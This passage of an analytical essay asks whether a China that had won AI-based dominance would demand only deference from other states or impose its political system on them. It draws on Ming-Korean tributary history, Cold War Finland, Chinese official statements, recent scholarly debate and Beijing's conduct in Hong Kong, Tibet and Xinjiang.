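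China's conduct to the north and west was far more violent. In the 1750s Qing armies destroyed the Zunghar state, a Mongol power in what is now Xinjiang, killed a large part of its population and annexed its territory. Kang doesn't dispute the violence, but he treats the steppe as a separate zone, whose nomads rejected Confucian ideas and never joined the hierarchy. The states that enjoyed the long peace had already copied much of China's writing, law and government. Modern Denmark has much less in common with the Communist Party than Choson Korea had with the Ming, so a Party with AI-based dominance might not treat Denmark as the Ming treated Korea. But conquest did not always bring conversion. The Qing ruled Mongolia and Tibet largely through local nobles and lamas.

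Two political scientists doubt that conviction ever restrained Chinese rulers. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Alastair Iain Johnston studied China's classic military texts and Ming debates about the Mongols. He found that officials mostly assumed that conflict was normal and that force was the best answer to it, and that the Ming attacked more often when they were strong. Yuan-kang Wang similarly found in *Harmony and War* (2011) that the Song and Ming dynasties expanded when they could and otherwise defended themselves, and that Confucian disapproval of war made little difference. On this view, emperors accepted the tributary order when they could not get more.

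Victoria Hui, another political scientist, argues in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that peace followed when each dynasty learned that campaigns in Vietnam or Korea could bankrupt the treasury and drive peasants into revolt. Lee is more sympathetic to the idea that ritual mattered, but gives an account of its origins that is consistent with Hui's argument. More than a thousand years before the Ming, the Han emperors began granting titles to foreign rulers because they ruled the whole known world in theory but lacked the power to do so.

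Some scholars also doubt that a tributary "system" existed at all. The historian Peter Perdue thinks that modern scholars built one out of many practices. The Qing dealt with Korea through investiture, with the Mongols through a separate frontier office, with Russia through treaties and with European merchants through the port of Canton. Cha prefers to speak of "tributary relations" and considers Korea the exception among them. The Ming listed 144 tributary states, but most sent only a few missions, and the powers most dangerous to the Ming stayed outside. Kuhn (2023), who also reviewed Sixiang Wang's book, agrees that no general framework explains Korea's relations with the Ming, which depended on choices by both sides. Chen, a historian at Shandong University, still defends the existence of a system, though he renames it the "investiture-tribute system".

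Perdue and Cha give good reasons not to think of deference as a Chinese tradition that the Party would naturally resume. Kang doesn't expect this either. He writes that the tributary order is gone for good and that few people now regard China as the cultural centre of the world. But the case for deference doesn't depend on such a tradition, because it is based on examples of a much stronger state leaving its neighbours' institutions alone for a long time, as China did with Korea's.

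Korea's value as a precedent depends on why the Ming left it alone. If they did so because Korea accepted their rank, a state with overwhelming AI might also be satisfied with acceptance. If they did so because conquest would have been ruinous, Korea is weak evidence about a hegemon that could conquer easily. The Vietnamese case favours the second explanation, because Vietnam had also accepted its rank, yet the Ming tried to rule it and gave up only after twenty expensive years. Both reasons applied to Korea, so it is hard to tell how much each one restrained the Ming.

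### Tianxia

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang has tried to turn the older Chinese idea of *tianxia* into a theory for the modern world, most prominently in *The Tianxia System* (2005). He thinks international politics goes wrong because it starts from nation-states, so that even bodies like the United Nations are mostly places where states bargain over national interests. He wants to start from the interests of the world as a whole. His model is the Zhou dynasty of about three thousand years ago, when one fairly small kingdom led many self-governing lords by offering them an order that served them better than fighting.

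Zhao's central principle is that tianxia has "no outside". In his view, no country or people is a permanent outsider or enemy, because a good enough order will turn enemies into members. He wants countries to join voluntarily, since they would gain from it, and he says the order should belong to everyone rather than to any one state.

William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese politics, replied in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that Zhao describes a new hegemony that updates imperial China's hierarchy. Somebody has to decide what is good for the world as a whole, and because Zhao ranks order above freedom and trusts wise elites more than voters, a small group that the rest of the world could not remove would decide. Callahan also objects that an order that includes the whole world has no place for people who want to stay out of it.

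Callahan's reply seems right, and it makes tianxia a poor model for a hegemon that demands only deference. The Ming did have an outside, since they could ignore a kingdom that stopped sending tribute, and they often did. A ruler who took "no outside" literally would have a reason to care how even a distant country like Uruguay is governed, and turning enemies into members sounds closer to conversion than to collecting tribute. However, Zhao is an academic and not a Party official, so his book is weak evidence about what the Party would do. Slogans such as Xi Jinping's "community of common destiny" sound similar but are vague enough to fit almost any outcome on the ladder.

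### Doshi's Chinese order

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, assembled a database of Chinese Communist Party documents, including leaders' memoirs and daily records, for *The Long Game* (2021). He argues that since 1989 China has followed a strategy to displace the United States, first by weakening American power over China, then by building its own influence in Asia, and since about 2016 by doing both worldwide. He thinks a hegemon controls other states by forcing them to comply, rewarding them for complying, or persuading them that it has a right to lead.

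In Asia, a completed Chinese order might include:

- the withdrawal of American forces from Japan and Korea, and the end of America's alliances in the region
- the removal of the US Navy from the western Pacific
- deference from China's neighbours
- unification with Taiwan
- a settlement of the disputes in the East and South China Seas.

Elsewhere Doshi expects China to have a looser "partial hegemony" over large parts of the developing world, which might gradually extend to the industrialised countries. Some popular Chinese writers describe this with Mao's advice to surround the cities from the countryside. Beijing would lead international institutions, split Western alliances, dominate technologies such as AI and have military bases around the world.

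Nearly everything on the Asian list concerns foreign policy and territory. Japan could meet all of those demands and keep its parliament. But Doshi expects domestic politics to be affected too. He thinks China would promote autocratic norms over liberal ones, and that its rewards would go mostly to well-connected elites, sometimes at the expense of voters. A government that relies on such rewards might become more corrupt and less answerable to the public even if Beijing never asked it to change a law.

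Reviewers found Doshi's claims about Asia more convincing than his claims about the world. Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, calls the framework sound but says the claims about global ambition are overstated. Xi's remark that China is moving closer to the centre of the world stage does not show that it wants to be the only superpower. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books thinks Doshi's own evidence suggests that China is more concerned with its borders than with the rest of the world. Chinese submarines, for example, are mainly meant to keep American ships away, and China's expeditionary forces have had the limited job of protecting Chinese citizens in places like Libya and Yemen.

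These objections rest partly on China's current capabilities, which an AI victory would change. China has one acknowledged overseas base, so its behavior today reveals little about how it would act with unlimited reach. But if the reviewers are also right about China's aims, its demands would shrink with distance, as they did under the Ming. South Korea would need Beijing's approval for its foreign policy, while Uruguay would face only occasional demands.

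### Finland in the Cold War

Doshi's Asian order resembles what Europeans call a sphere of influence. Unlike in a tributary order, the members of a sphere remain formally equal to the dominant power, so there are no rituals of rank, and the main purpose is to keep a rival out. The dominant power's control is also mostly unofficial, which makes it harder for a weak state to know exactly what it has agreed to.

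Cold War Finland shows how a democracy can live under such an arrangement. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and lost territory both times, but the Soviets never occupied the country. In a 1948 treaty, Finland promised to resist if Germany or its allies attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. It stayed out of Western alliances and kept its competing parties, courts and market economy.

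Moscow still influenced who governed Finland. In 1958 it disliked a new coalition government, so it withdrew its ambassador and suspended trade talks, and the government fell within months. In 1961 it proposed military consultations with Finland shortly before a presidential election. President Urho Kekkonen, whom Moscow trusted, won easily after his main challenger dropped out. In 1973 the Finnish parliament extended his term by four years without an election, and he held office for more than twenty-five years in total.

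Finns also censored themselves. Newspapers and broadcasters were careful about criticising the Soviet Union, and the film board banned a film of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*. When a Finnish publisher declined his *Gulag Archipelago*, a Swedish firm published the translation. The Finnish authorities also returned some Soviet citizens who had fled across the border. West German politicians began to use "Finlandization" as a term of abuse for this kind of caution.

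So Finland gave the Soviets deference in foreign policy, limits on speech and asylum, and at times a friendly government, which are the second, third and fourth rungs of the ladder. It never reached the fifth, a change of regime. Finland is a close test of the worry that a long series of vetoes amounts to a new regime, and it fared better than one might expect. Parliamentary elections stayed competitive throughout, and Finland had no one-party state to dismantle when the Soviet Union collapsed. It joined the European Union in 1995 and NATO in 2023.

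However, Stalin held back partly because the Finns had fought hard and occupying their country might have pushed neutral Sweden towards the West. A hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage would have neither worry.

### What the bargain might look like with AI

Any AI version of the tributary bargain is a guess based on the older ones. Most of the Ming practices have a plausible counterpart:

| Ming practice | Possible AI counterpart |
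|---|---|
| Investiture of each new king | Renewal of access to the best models for each new government |
| A yearly calendar from the imperial court | Model updates and technical standards from the hegemon |
| Duty-free trade and generous gifts | Cheap chips, computing power and scientific results |
| Limits on envoys' contacts and book purchases | Limits on computing power, and no copies of the models themselves |
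| Troops to defend Korea from Japan | Defence against cyberattacks, missiles and hostile AI |
| Self-rule at home | Self-rule at home |

Suppose an election brings a new government to power in Canada. It confirms that Canada will build no frontier AI, join no hostile alliance and let inspectors into its data centres. The hegemon then renews Canada's access to models for hospitals, factories and research. If the government breaks a promise, the hegemon slows the service before considering anything more drastic. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to a defeated China has much the same structure.

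Many countries would probably agree to defer. They would have little choice, and the hegemon could offer them far more than the silk and calendars that Chinese emperors gave to tributary states. If AI cured diseases and multiplied incomes, the hegemon could share those benefits with ordinary people in the deferring countries at almost no cost to itself.

But the AI version would be more one-sided than Ming China's relationship with Korea. Choson Korea could feed itself and run its government without Chinese help, so losing the emperor's favour was unpleasant but usually survivable. A country that ran its hospitals on rented AI would suffer within days of losing it. The Ming also needed Korea to keep the border near Beijing quiet, which gave the Koreans some bargaining power. An AI hegemon with robot soldiers and automated factories would need almost nothing from Canada except that it stay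 weak.

The hegemon could also see much more of what subordinate states did. Lee argues that investiture worked partly because it was ambiguous. The emperor could see it as submission, while the Koreans could see it as part of a moral order in which they had an honourable place. Vietnam's rulers went further, presenting themselves as tributary kings to Beijing and as emperors at home. A company that supplied the AI for a country's ministries and newspapers could quickly notice such a discrepancy. But the Chinese emperor in 1482 also had the evidence and preferred to ignore it. With better surveillance, a ruler could no longer claim ignorance, but one who wanted to avoid trouble could still choose not to use it.

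### Whether the demands would climb

Deference would be stable if the hegemon had no reason to keep asking for more. The Korean record is fairly encouraging. The Ming demanded the most from Choson at the beginning and end of their relations, when they feared losing Liaodong, and the least during the roughly two hundred secure years in between. A hegemon that had defeated every rival should feel safer than the Ming ever did, and so have less reason to increase its demands.

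The Party's idea of safety, however, includes what people say. The Ming worried about Korean armies, while Document No. 9 warns about foreign newspapers, charities and exiles. The Party would therefore probably demand limits on speech from the start, without first having to grow more ambitious. Beijing already uses trade to punish governments that offend it over such matters. A total victory would also make the usual foreign-policy demands less important, since other states would have no hostile alliance left to join and no rival navy to invite in. Most of the Party's remaining demands would concern speech, asylum and political leaders.

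Pressure can also come from inside the weaker country. Injo's predecessor, King Kwanghae, had tried to stay on good terms with both the declining Ming and the rising Manchus. This was sensible, but by then Korea's educated elite had made loyalty to the Ming a moral duty, and Kwanghae's opponents accused him of ingratitude when they deposed him in 1623. The Ming had not asked them to, and some Ming officials wanted to punish the rebels. Kekkonen likewise gained at home from being the man Moscow trusted.

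An AI hegemon would tempt politicians everywhere to use its displeasure against their rivals. A Canadian opposition leader could tell voters that the prime minister's remarks about Tibet were putting the country's access to medical AI at risk, and she might be right. After a few such elections, parties would stop nominating people whom Beijing disliked. Canadians could still vote freely on taxes and schools, but they would have no real choice on anything Beijing cared about, even if it never vetoed a candidate. Whether this still counts as deference is partly a matter of definition, but Canadians would have lost less than under one-party rule, and they could recover what they had lost more easily if the hegemon ever weakened.

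The last step, from controlling speech and leaders to replacing the regime, would need a further motive. One candidate, discussed in the previous section, is the example that a successful democracy sets for Chinese citizens. Finland again offers a precedent. From the 1960s on, people in northern Estonia, then part of the Soviet Union, could pick up Finnish television and see how well their neighbours lived. Soviet officials disliked this but did not treat it as a reason to end Finnish democracy. Estonia left the Soviet Union in 1991, and the Party, which has studied the Soviet collapse closely, might conclude that Moscow was too tolerant.

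## The case that it would leave other governments alone

People who expect a victorious China to leave other governments alone begin with its promise to do so. Chinese leaders first made the promise in 1954, when their country was poor and had few friends, and they still make it now that China has the world's second-largest defence budget. The promise proves little by itself, but China has also been fairly cautious abroad, and there are plausible reasons why the Party might not care how foreigners choose their rulers.

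### What China has promised

China first promised to leave other governments alone in an April 1954 agreement with India on trade across the Tibetan border. The preamble listed five principles: respect for each other's territory and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. China has since offered these Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence to nearly every other state and has written them into its constitution. They commit China to treating democracies and dictatorships alike and, read literally, rule out almost every demand on the ladder.

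What the principles protect depends on what counts as internal. By signing them, India accepted Tibet as a region of China, although the Party had annexed it by force only a few years earlier. The principles have never protected a place that Beijing considers its own, and under them foreign criticism of Chinese rule there counts as interference. They also apply to both sides, so if Canada lets Tibetan exiles campaign in Toronto, Beijing can say that Canada interfered first. And because they protect governments rather than voters, if a president who lost an election asked China to help him stay in office, China could arguably do so without violating them.

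Xi Jinping made two statements in 2017 that are compatible, though people often quote them as contradictory. In October he told the Party's national congress that Chinese socialism offered a "new option" to countries that want to develop quickly and stay independent. In December he told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it. Other countries can decline an option, so Xi could offer one while ruling out coercion. He still left the Party free to promote its model. In the December speech he also promised to bring 15,000 members of foreign parties to China over five years, presumably hoping that some of them would like what they saw.

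Xi's October speech also comes closest to covering a Chinese victory in AI, because he said that China would never seek hegemony "no matter what stage of development it reaches". Deng Xiaoping had gone further in 1974, when he told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower and bullied others, the people of the world should help the Chinese people overthrow it, though this assumed that they would be able to.

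Three of the global initiatives Xi has since launched bear on this promise. In the Global Security Initiative of April 2022, he called on states to respect the social systems other countries choose and to take one another's "legitimate security concerns" seriously. He also endorsed "indivisible security", the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense. Russia had used the same idea a few months earlier to demand that NATO stop expanding. A dominant China could use it to veto its neighbours' alliances and weapons. China already punished South Korea economically in 2016 and 2017 for accepting an American missile-defence system.

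The Global Civilization Initiative of March 2023 contains the most direct promise not to convert other countries. In it, Xi asked countries to refrain from imposing their values or models on others and from stirring up ideological confrontation. He was probably thinking of America, but the rule would bind China too. Beijing could, however, count a lot of ordinary speech as ideological confrontation. If a Danish newspaper called for free elections in China, Beijing could cite the initiative in a complaint to Denmark about its press.

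In September 2025 Xi added the Global Governance Initiative, which calls for sovereign equality, respect for international law and a larger voice for developing countries. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What China Doesn't Want*, take it as a sign of modest aims, since Xi explicitly wants to preserve the United Nations system. But the present system suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council. The Munich Security Conference's annual report (2025) finds that China has blocked serious attempts to reform the Council. It also describes Chinese efforts to put Chinese officials in charge of international bodies and to write Party principles into those bodies' documents. A promise not to interfere in other countries' domestic politics would not rule this out.

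Chinese leaders have ruled out imposing a political system on other countries by force, about as clearly as diplomatic language allows. Their statements still leave them free to try to persuade other governments and to take offence at what those governments do.

### An autocracy without a mission

One reason the Party might keep its promise after victory is that it isn't trying to convert other countries to its system. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated America's opening to China in the 1970s, argues in *On China* (2011) that both countries see themselves as exceptional but draw different conclusions from it. In a passage that Panickssery quotes, he writes that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, whereas "China does not proselytize" and does not claim that its institutions are relevant abroad. On this view, a Chinese leader can think his system is the best in the world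 and still see no point in spreading it to other countries.

Kissinger's contrast fits the emperors better than it fits the Party, which under Mao supported communist insurgents in several countries. Xi's "new option," which came six years after the book, is a mild claim that Chinese institutions are relevant abroad. A state that feels superior but doesn't proselytize may still expect deference, as the Ming did.

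A more recent version of the argument is based on fear rather than culture. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, made it in *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article. According to Kuo's (2025) summary in the podcast episode *What Does China Want?*, she argues that the Chinese Communist Party's foreign policy serves mainly to keep the Party in power at home, and that its actions abroad are mostly defensive. In her view, the Party wants a world that accommodates its own autocracy but is not deliberately trying to spread autocracy to others.

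The case for imposition rests on the same motive, so the disagreement is about how much safety the Party needs. Disarming other countries would be enough if the Party feared only their governments, but not if it also feared the example they set. *Safeguarding socialism*, an article from the research group Sinopsis, argues that the Party ultimately wants to eliminate risk by reshaping the international environment to reflect China's own way of governing, which suggests that disarming other countries would not be enough.

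Weiss's reading fits one piece of evidence better. China Leadership Monitor finds that the authorities under Xi have given the military a smaller role in countering external threats, even as its arsenal has grown. A government that planned to remove foreign threats at their source would probably have given it a larger one, though it might still do so once its armed forces were strong enough.

Panickssery argues from China's conduct that it would leave other governments alone. China has one foreign base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while America has more than 700 bases and allies across Europe and Asia. China spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on its armed forces, against 3.4 percent in America and 2.1 percent in France. It has pledged unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled almost all its land borders peacefully, often taking the smaller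 part of the disputed territory, with India as the main exception. He also thinks China has little history of ideological crusades overseas, whereas the British suppressed the slave trade at great cost and the Americans and Soviets intervened in other countries' civil wars.

He overstates some of this. He says China has "literally never" attacked a country it does not border, but the Ming admiral Zheng He fought a Sri Lankan ruler around 1411 and carried him off to the Ming court. Military spending as a share of GDP is also a better measure of how much a government cares about military power than of how much it has. China's low share still comes to almost $300 billion a year, and the country is rapidly building more nuclear warheads. But the general picture is right, because a government that badly wanted to run other countries would probably have more than one overseas base by now.

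Taylor Fravel, in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), found that China had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. He also found that it usually compromised when the government faced trouble at home, such as the revolt in Tibet in 1959, and needed its neighbours' help or at least their neutrality. If he is right, the government conceded because it put its own survival ahead of territory, and the concessions are no guide to what it would do once it no longer needed its neighbours.

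Defenders of this view also repeat the point raised against Amodei that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, not how it treats others. Britain had an elected parliament while it ruled India, and Oman is an absolute monarchy that few of its neighbours fear. But the point offers less reassurance, because domestic institutions affect who can stop a leader who changes his mind about leaving other countries alone. An American president who wanted to conquer Brazil would have to worry about Congress and the next election, at least while both still worked, whereas a general secretary would have to worry only about his colleagues.

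### The evidence from the Party's own words

Scobell and He (2026) complain that every camp in the American debate is obsessed with what China can do and neglects what it intends. The most systematic attempt to study the intentions is by Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, which appeared in the journal *International Security*. They used the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, the Party magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They ran computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles and more than 300 of Xi's speeches, and concentrated on three phrases:

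- "Struggle". Xi uses the word often, and foreigners tend to hear a call to conflict. According to a reader's review of the study on Sinica, the podcast's website, it refers overwhelmingly to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.
- "The East is rising and the West is declining". Xi has used this since 2021, and American hawks treat it as a statement of ambition. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kang and colleagues report that it has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They read it as a description of how power is shifting, which leaders mostly use to argue for strengthening the state at home.
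- "No intention to replace the United States". When Xi talks about the rise of the East, he often goes on to say that China does not want to change the United States or replace it.

They also analysed the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, and found that he mentioned it most often alongside ideas like cooperation and development. They closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and found no mention of wanting to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

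Kang and colleagues conclude from this that China is a status quo power, more worried about its own stability than about expansion. They say it cares about its borders, its sovereignty over places such as Taiwan and Tibet, and its trade, and they describe these aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited. They trace most of them back to the Qing dynasty, which predates both Xi and the Party. They add that the list has not grown as China has become richer, although most theories of international relations predict that a state's interests will expand with its power.

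Their best evidence for that last claim is territorial. They point out that the Qing empire at its height covered about 13 million square kilometres, compared with 9.4 million for China today, and that Beijing doesn't claim most of the difference. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby. In the 1950s the Party removed two of the eleven dashes that marked China's claims in the South China Sea on its maps, apparently to please North Vietnam.

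*What Does China Want?* states that China "is not exporting ideology", since the Party presents its socialism as having Chinese characteristics and not as a model for the world. It quotes a 2023 speech in which Xi recommended China's growth policies to developing countries but said the model could not be exported. The paper describes the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, as a way to use up spare industrial capacity and win support for its position on Taiwan.

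This claim about ideology is the study's most important one for predicting what a hegemon would do to other countries' institutions, but the three phrases hardly test it. They concern whether China is combative and whether it wants America's place. A China that wanted neither war nor American-style leadership could still prefer its neighbours to be one-party states. A more direct test would examine every passage in which officials recommend Chinese institutions to foreigners and check whether the recommendation ever becomes a demand. The search could start with the phrases "new option" and "Chinese wisdom".

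The paper's reading of at least one speech is also too generous. According to the paper, Xi's 2021 address for the Party's centenary mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression overseas. But Xi also said in the speech that the Party had created a new model for human advancement, and he promised to keep building the Belt and Road. Both statements concern China's role abroad, though neither is a plan for hegemony.

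The study was immediately controversial. Kuo notes that Da Wei, Weiss and others had already defended similar views, and he agrees with them. China's state broadcaster also welcomed the findings, reporting them under the headline *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025). Its approval shows that the Party likes foreigners to believe the findings, but doesn't count against them.

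### The critics' letters

In summer 2026 *International Security* published a *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026) with letters about the study and a reply from its authors. The critics were Rush Doshi, who thinks the same kind of Party documents reveal a plan to displace America; Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall; Jamie Gruffydd-Jones; and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou. Their objections are worth considering separately, because some would do more than others to weaken the view that China would leave other governments alone.

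Ghiselli and Hall object to counting words because Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for "the United States" misses much of what they say about it. Their objection seems right, and the omission could seriously bias the finding about cooperation. When Xi launched the Global Security Initiative, for example, he condemned "Cold War mentality" and bloc confrontation without naming the United States. If diplomats name the country when they are being polite and use euphemisms when they are not, a sample selected by name will make them look more cooperative than they are. Rerunning the analysis with the euphemisms included would address this. It would probably show more hostility to the United States, but not necessarily a wish to change how Americans govern themselves.

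According to *We want to know what China wants*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, Doshi objects that the study's selection of evidence makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. In the article, Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, treats the criticism as important but asks the critics what would change their minds. If they read China's military spending, anger at American deployments and fear of containment all as signs of ambition, then nothing China does could count as evidence against that ambition.

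The absence of hegemonic aims from Chinese speeches is weak evidence that China has none, because the speeches would look much the same either way. A reader who commented on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a post defending the study, notes that states seeking hegemony rarely say so. Imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere", and other powers said they were protecting their trade or recovering lost land.

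States that want to spread a political system have promoted it openly. Revolutionary France publicly offered help to any people that wanted its freedom, the early Soviet Union founded an international organisation for world revolution, and American presidents regularly talk about democracy. A state with a missionary motive needs to win supporters abroad, so it has to promote its system in public. Chinese speeches don't do this, which is decent evidence that the Party has no such motive. It is much weaker evidence against a defensive motive for imposing its system, because a Party that wanted to get rid of foreign democracies out of fear would have good reason to keep quiet until it could act.

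Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in the same *Correspondence*, makes the simplest objection, that the data show only what China says it wants. The article had acknowledged that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty, but argued that the Party also puts these statements in schoolbooks, so they at least show what it wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe.

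Pekingnology offers a better version of this answer. It argues that the Party has told 1.4 billion people, including its own 100 million members, that China is peaceful and does not seek hegemony. Contradicting that message later would be embarrassing, so the message restrains the Party even if nobody at the top believes it. This is a reasonable point, but the Party has survived larger embarrassments. In the 1950s it taught the Chinese to look up to the Soviet Union as an elder brother, and by 1969 it was preparing them for war with it. In late 2022 it abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after defending it for nearly three years. The Party might also be able to dominate other states without openly contradicting its message. The Soviet Union promised in the Warsaw Pact treaty of 1955 not to interfere in its allies' internal affairs, and when it invaded Hungary the next year, it described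 the invasion as help.

Pekingnology also complains that analysts tend to believe Chinese officials' threats but not their reassurances. Some asymmetry is reasonable, since any government gains from seeming peaceful and fewer gain from seeming dangerous. But the post is right that threats can also be bluster.

The last objection concerns China's behaviour. In a letter quoted by T.wai (2026), the Turin institute where he is a fellow, Ghiselli argues that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has taken more risks and acted more often as it has grown stronger. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu made a similar argument earlier in Asia Times. He says China's claims could hardly grow because they were already enormous, but it now enforces them harder, with bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, military infrastructure along the Indian border and more pressure on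 Taiwan.

Roy also disputes the idea that a government absorbed in its own security is safe for its neighbours. Mao entered the Korean War in 1950 partly because he doubted that his new regime could survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. China has encroached on Bhutan, which Roy sees as punishment for sheltering Tibetan refugees. During the pandemic, China restricted trade with Australia after Canberra asked for an investigation into the virus's origins. Kang and colleagues concede that China "often threatens and coerces" other countries, but say it mostly does so when it feels that they have directly threatened its core interests.

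That defence concedes more than it seems to, because it counts the primacy of the Communist Party among China's core interests. Unlike the claim to Taiwan, this interest isn't tied to a particular territory, so a refugee camp in Bhutan or a speech in Canberra can threaten it. Pekingnology suggests asking whether China's growing power has led it to use coercion over more issues, or only to coerce harder over the same ones. On territory, China seems to be coercing harder over the same issues. On the Party's reputation, the distinction may not matter, because a stronger China would notice more insults and be able to punish more of them.

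Still, none of Roy's examples after 1950 involves replacing a political system, and he says that the danger for most of the region is Finlandization. The critics considerably weaken the claim that China would leave others alone in every respect, but they give less reason to think it would impose one-party rule on anyone. Most of their evidence fits a demand for deference.

### Whether a sincere promise would survive victory

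Even if every Chinese official who repeats the promise means it, they are making it while other states can still resist China. Da Wei, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing whom Kuo quotes, says that China has neither a strong appetite nor the capability to replace America as the leading country. An AI victory would give China the capability, and Da may not know how that would affect its appetite. Panickssery raises this doubt about his own argument. A European in 1895 could have dismissed America because it had almost no army, and would soon have been wrong.

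Only some of Chinese officials' reasons for believing in non-interference depend on China being weak. One of these is plainly self-protection. China offers not to meddle in other countries and asks them not to meddle in China. This bargain suits a state that fears foreign-backed revolutions, but a hegemon could stop foreign meddling without offering anything in return. Even an official who had believed in the principle all his life could therefore lose his main reason for it once China was dominant.

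Another, longer-lasting reason is that imposing one-party rule abroad would contradict the Party's argument for it at home. The Party tells its citizens that each country's institutions must suit its own history and conditions, and uses this to explain why China does not need competitive elections. If it imposed one-party rule on Denmark, it would be conceding that a political system can be right for everyone, which is the idea of universal values that the Party instructed officials to resist in Document No. 9. The Party could no doubt explain away the contradiction. But leaving Denmark alone would require no explanation, and a Denmark that obviously posed no military threat would be a convenient example of Chinese tolerance. This may be the best argument that the Party would leave other governments alone, because it gives a dominant Party a selfish reason for restraint.

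A more general argument is that victory wouldn't change the Party's ideas much. Legro (2007) argued in *What China Will Want* that a country's ideas about foreign policy don't simply follow from its power. They tend to persist while they seem to be working, and change when events discredit them and a popular alternative is ready. An AI victory would be the greatest success in the Party's history, so on this theory its official doctrine should survive. But the Party would have to decide which part of that doctrine had succeeded, and it seems more likely to credit technology and its own control than non-interference.

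China's past changes of doctrine offer evidence for both sides. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025) cites the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong's account of how the country moved from "keeping a low profile" to "striving for achievement". The low profile was Deng's advice to a weak country, and Xi dropped it as China grew stronger. China has kept non-interference, at least in words, which suggests that its leaders see the low profile as a tactic and non-interference as a principle.

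Even if a ruler holds non-interference as a principle, his successors may not. The Ming emperor Hongwu left his descendants written instructions not to invade fifteen named foreign countries, because conquering them would bring China no benefit. He seems to have meant it, since he attacked none of them. But his son Yongle invaded Vietnam, which was on the list, eight years after Hongwu died in 1398. Xi is 73, and whoever holds power after an AI victory may be someone whose views on non-interference nobody has had a reason to study.

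## What China has done to political systems abroad

How China has used the power it already has is better evidence of what it would do with AI-based dominance than its promises are. It has had almost complete power over Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, a good deal of power over a few weak neighbours, and little more than trade and persuasion to use on everyone else. But it regards Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang as part of China, so it is hard to tell whether it treated them as it did because it had the power to or because it considered them its own.

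### Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang

In a joint declaration with Britain in 1984, China promised that after it took back Hong Kong in 1997, the city would keep its capitalist system, its courts and its freedoms of speech, press and assembly for fifty years. The Basic Law, which China's legislature passed in 1990 as a constitution for the city, also named universal suffrage as the ultimate aim for choosing the legislature and the chief executive. Britain had never let the people of Hong Kong elect their governor, so on paper the Basic Law offered them more democracy than colonial rule had.

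For about two decades China kept much of the bargain. When about half a million people marched against a national security bill in 2003, the Hong Kong government dropped it. Newspapers printed what no mainland paper could, and crowds gathered every June to remember the Tiananmen massacre. But Beijing never gave voters a real choice under the universal suffrage it had promised. In 2014 it ruled that they could elect the chief executive only from candidates approved by a largely pro-Beijing committee, and protesters occupied parts of the city for 79 days.

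Beijing's tolerance of opposition in Hong Kong ended after the protests of 2019. The protests began over a bill to allow extradition to the mainland and grew into a movement for full democracy. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, bypassing Hong Kong's legislature. The law sets penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and is written to cover acts by foreigners anywhere in the world. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and set up a committee to vet every candidate. The main opposition newspaper, *Apple Daily*, closed that June after police raided it and the authorities froze its accounts. In 2024 a court jailed 45 people over an unofficial primary election,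 and in December 2025 the Democratic Party, once the city's largest opposition party, disbanded.

Beijing has changed Hong Kong's regime. The city's voters can no longer put opponents of the government into office, although Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs border and common-law courts.

Beijing's promise to Tibet was broader but didn't last as long. In the Seventeen Point Agreement of 1951, which Tibetan delegates signed after Chinese troops had defeated their army, Beijing promised not to change Tibet's political system or the powers of the Dalai Lama. The arrangement resembled a tributary one, except that Chinese troops were stationed in Tibet. Beijing did not apply the agreement to the Tibetan areas further east, and when the Party forced land reform on them in the mid-1950s, a revolt began there and reached Lhasa in 1959. The Dalai Lama fled to India, and Beijing dissolved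 his government and put the Party in charge.

Xinjiang, which the Party has governed since 1949, got no such promise. Since 2017 the Party has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps there. By then no rival institutions remained, and the Party targeted religion, language and family life. It also tested new methods of control in the region. One policing system combines biometric, financial and behavioural data to flag people as suspicious, according to Just Security's *China's Global 'Concierge Services' to Strengthen Fellow Authoritarians*.

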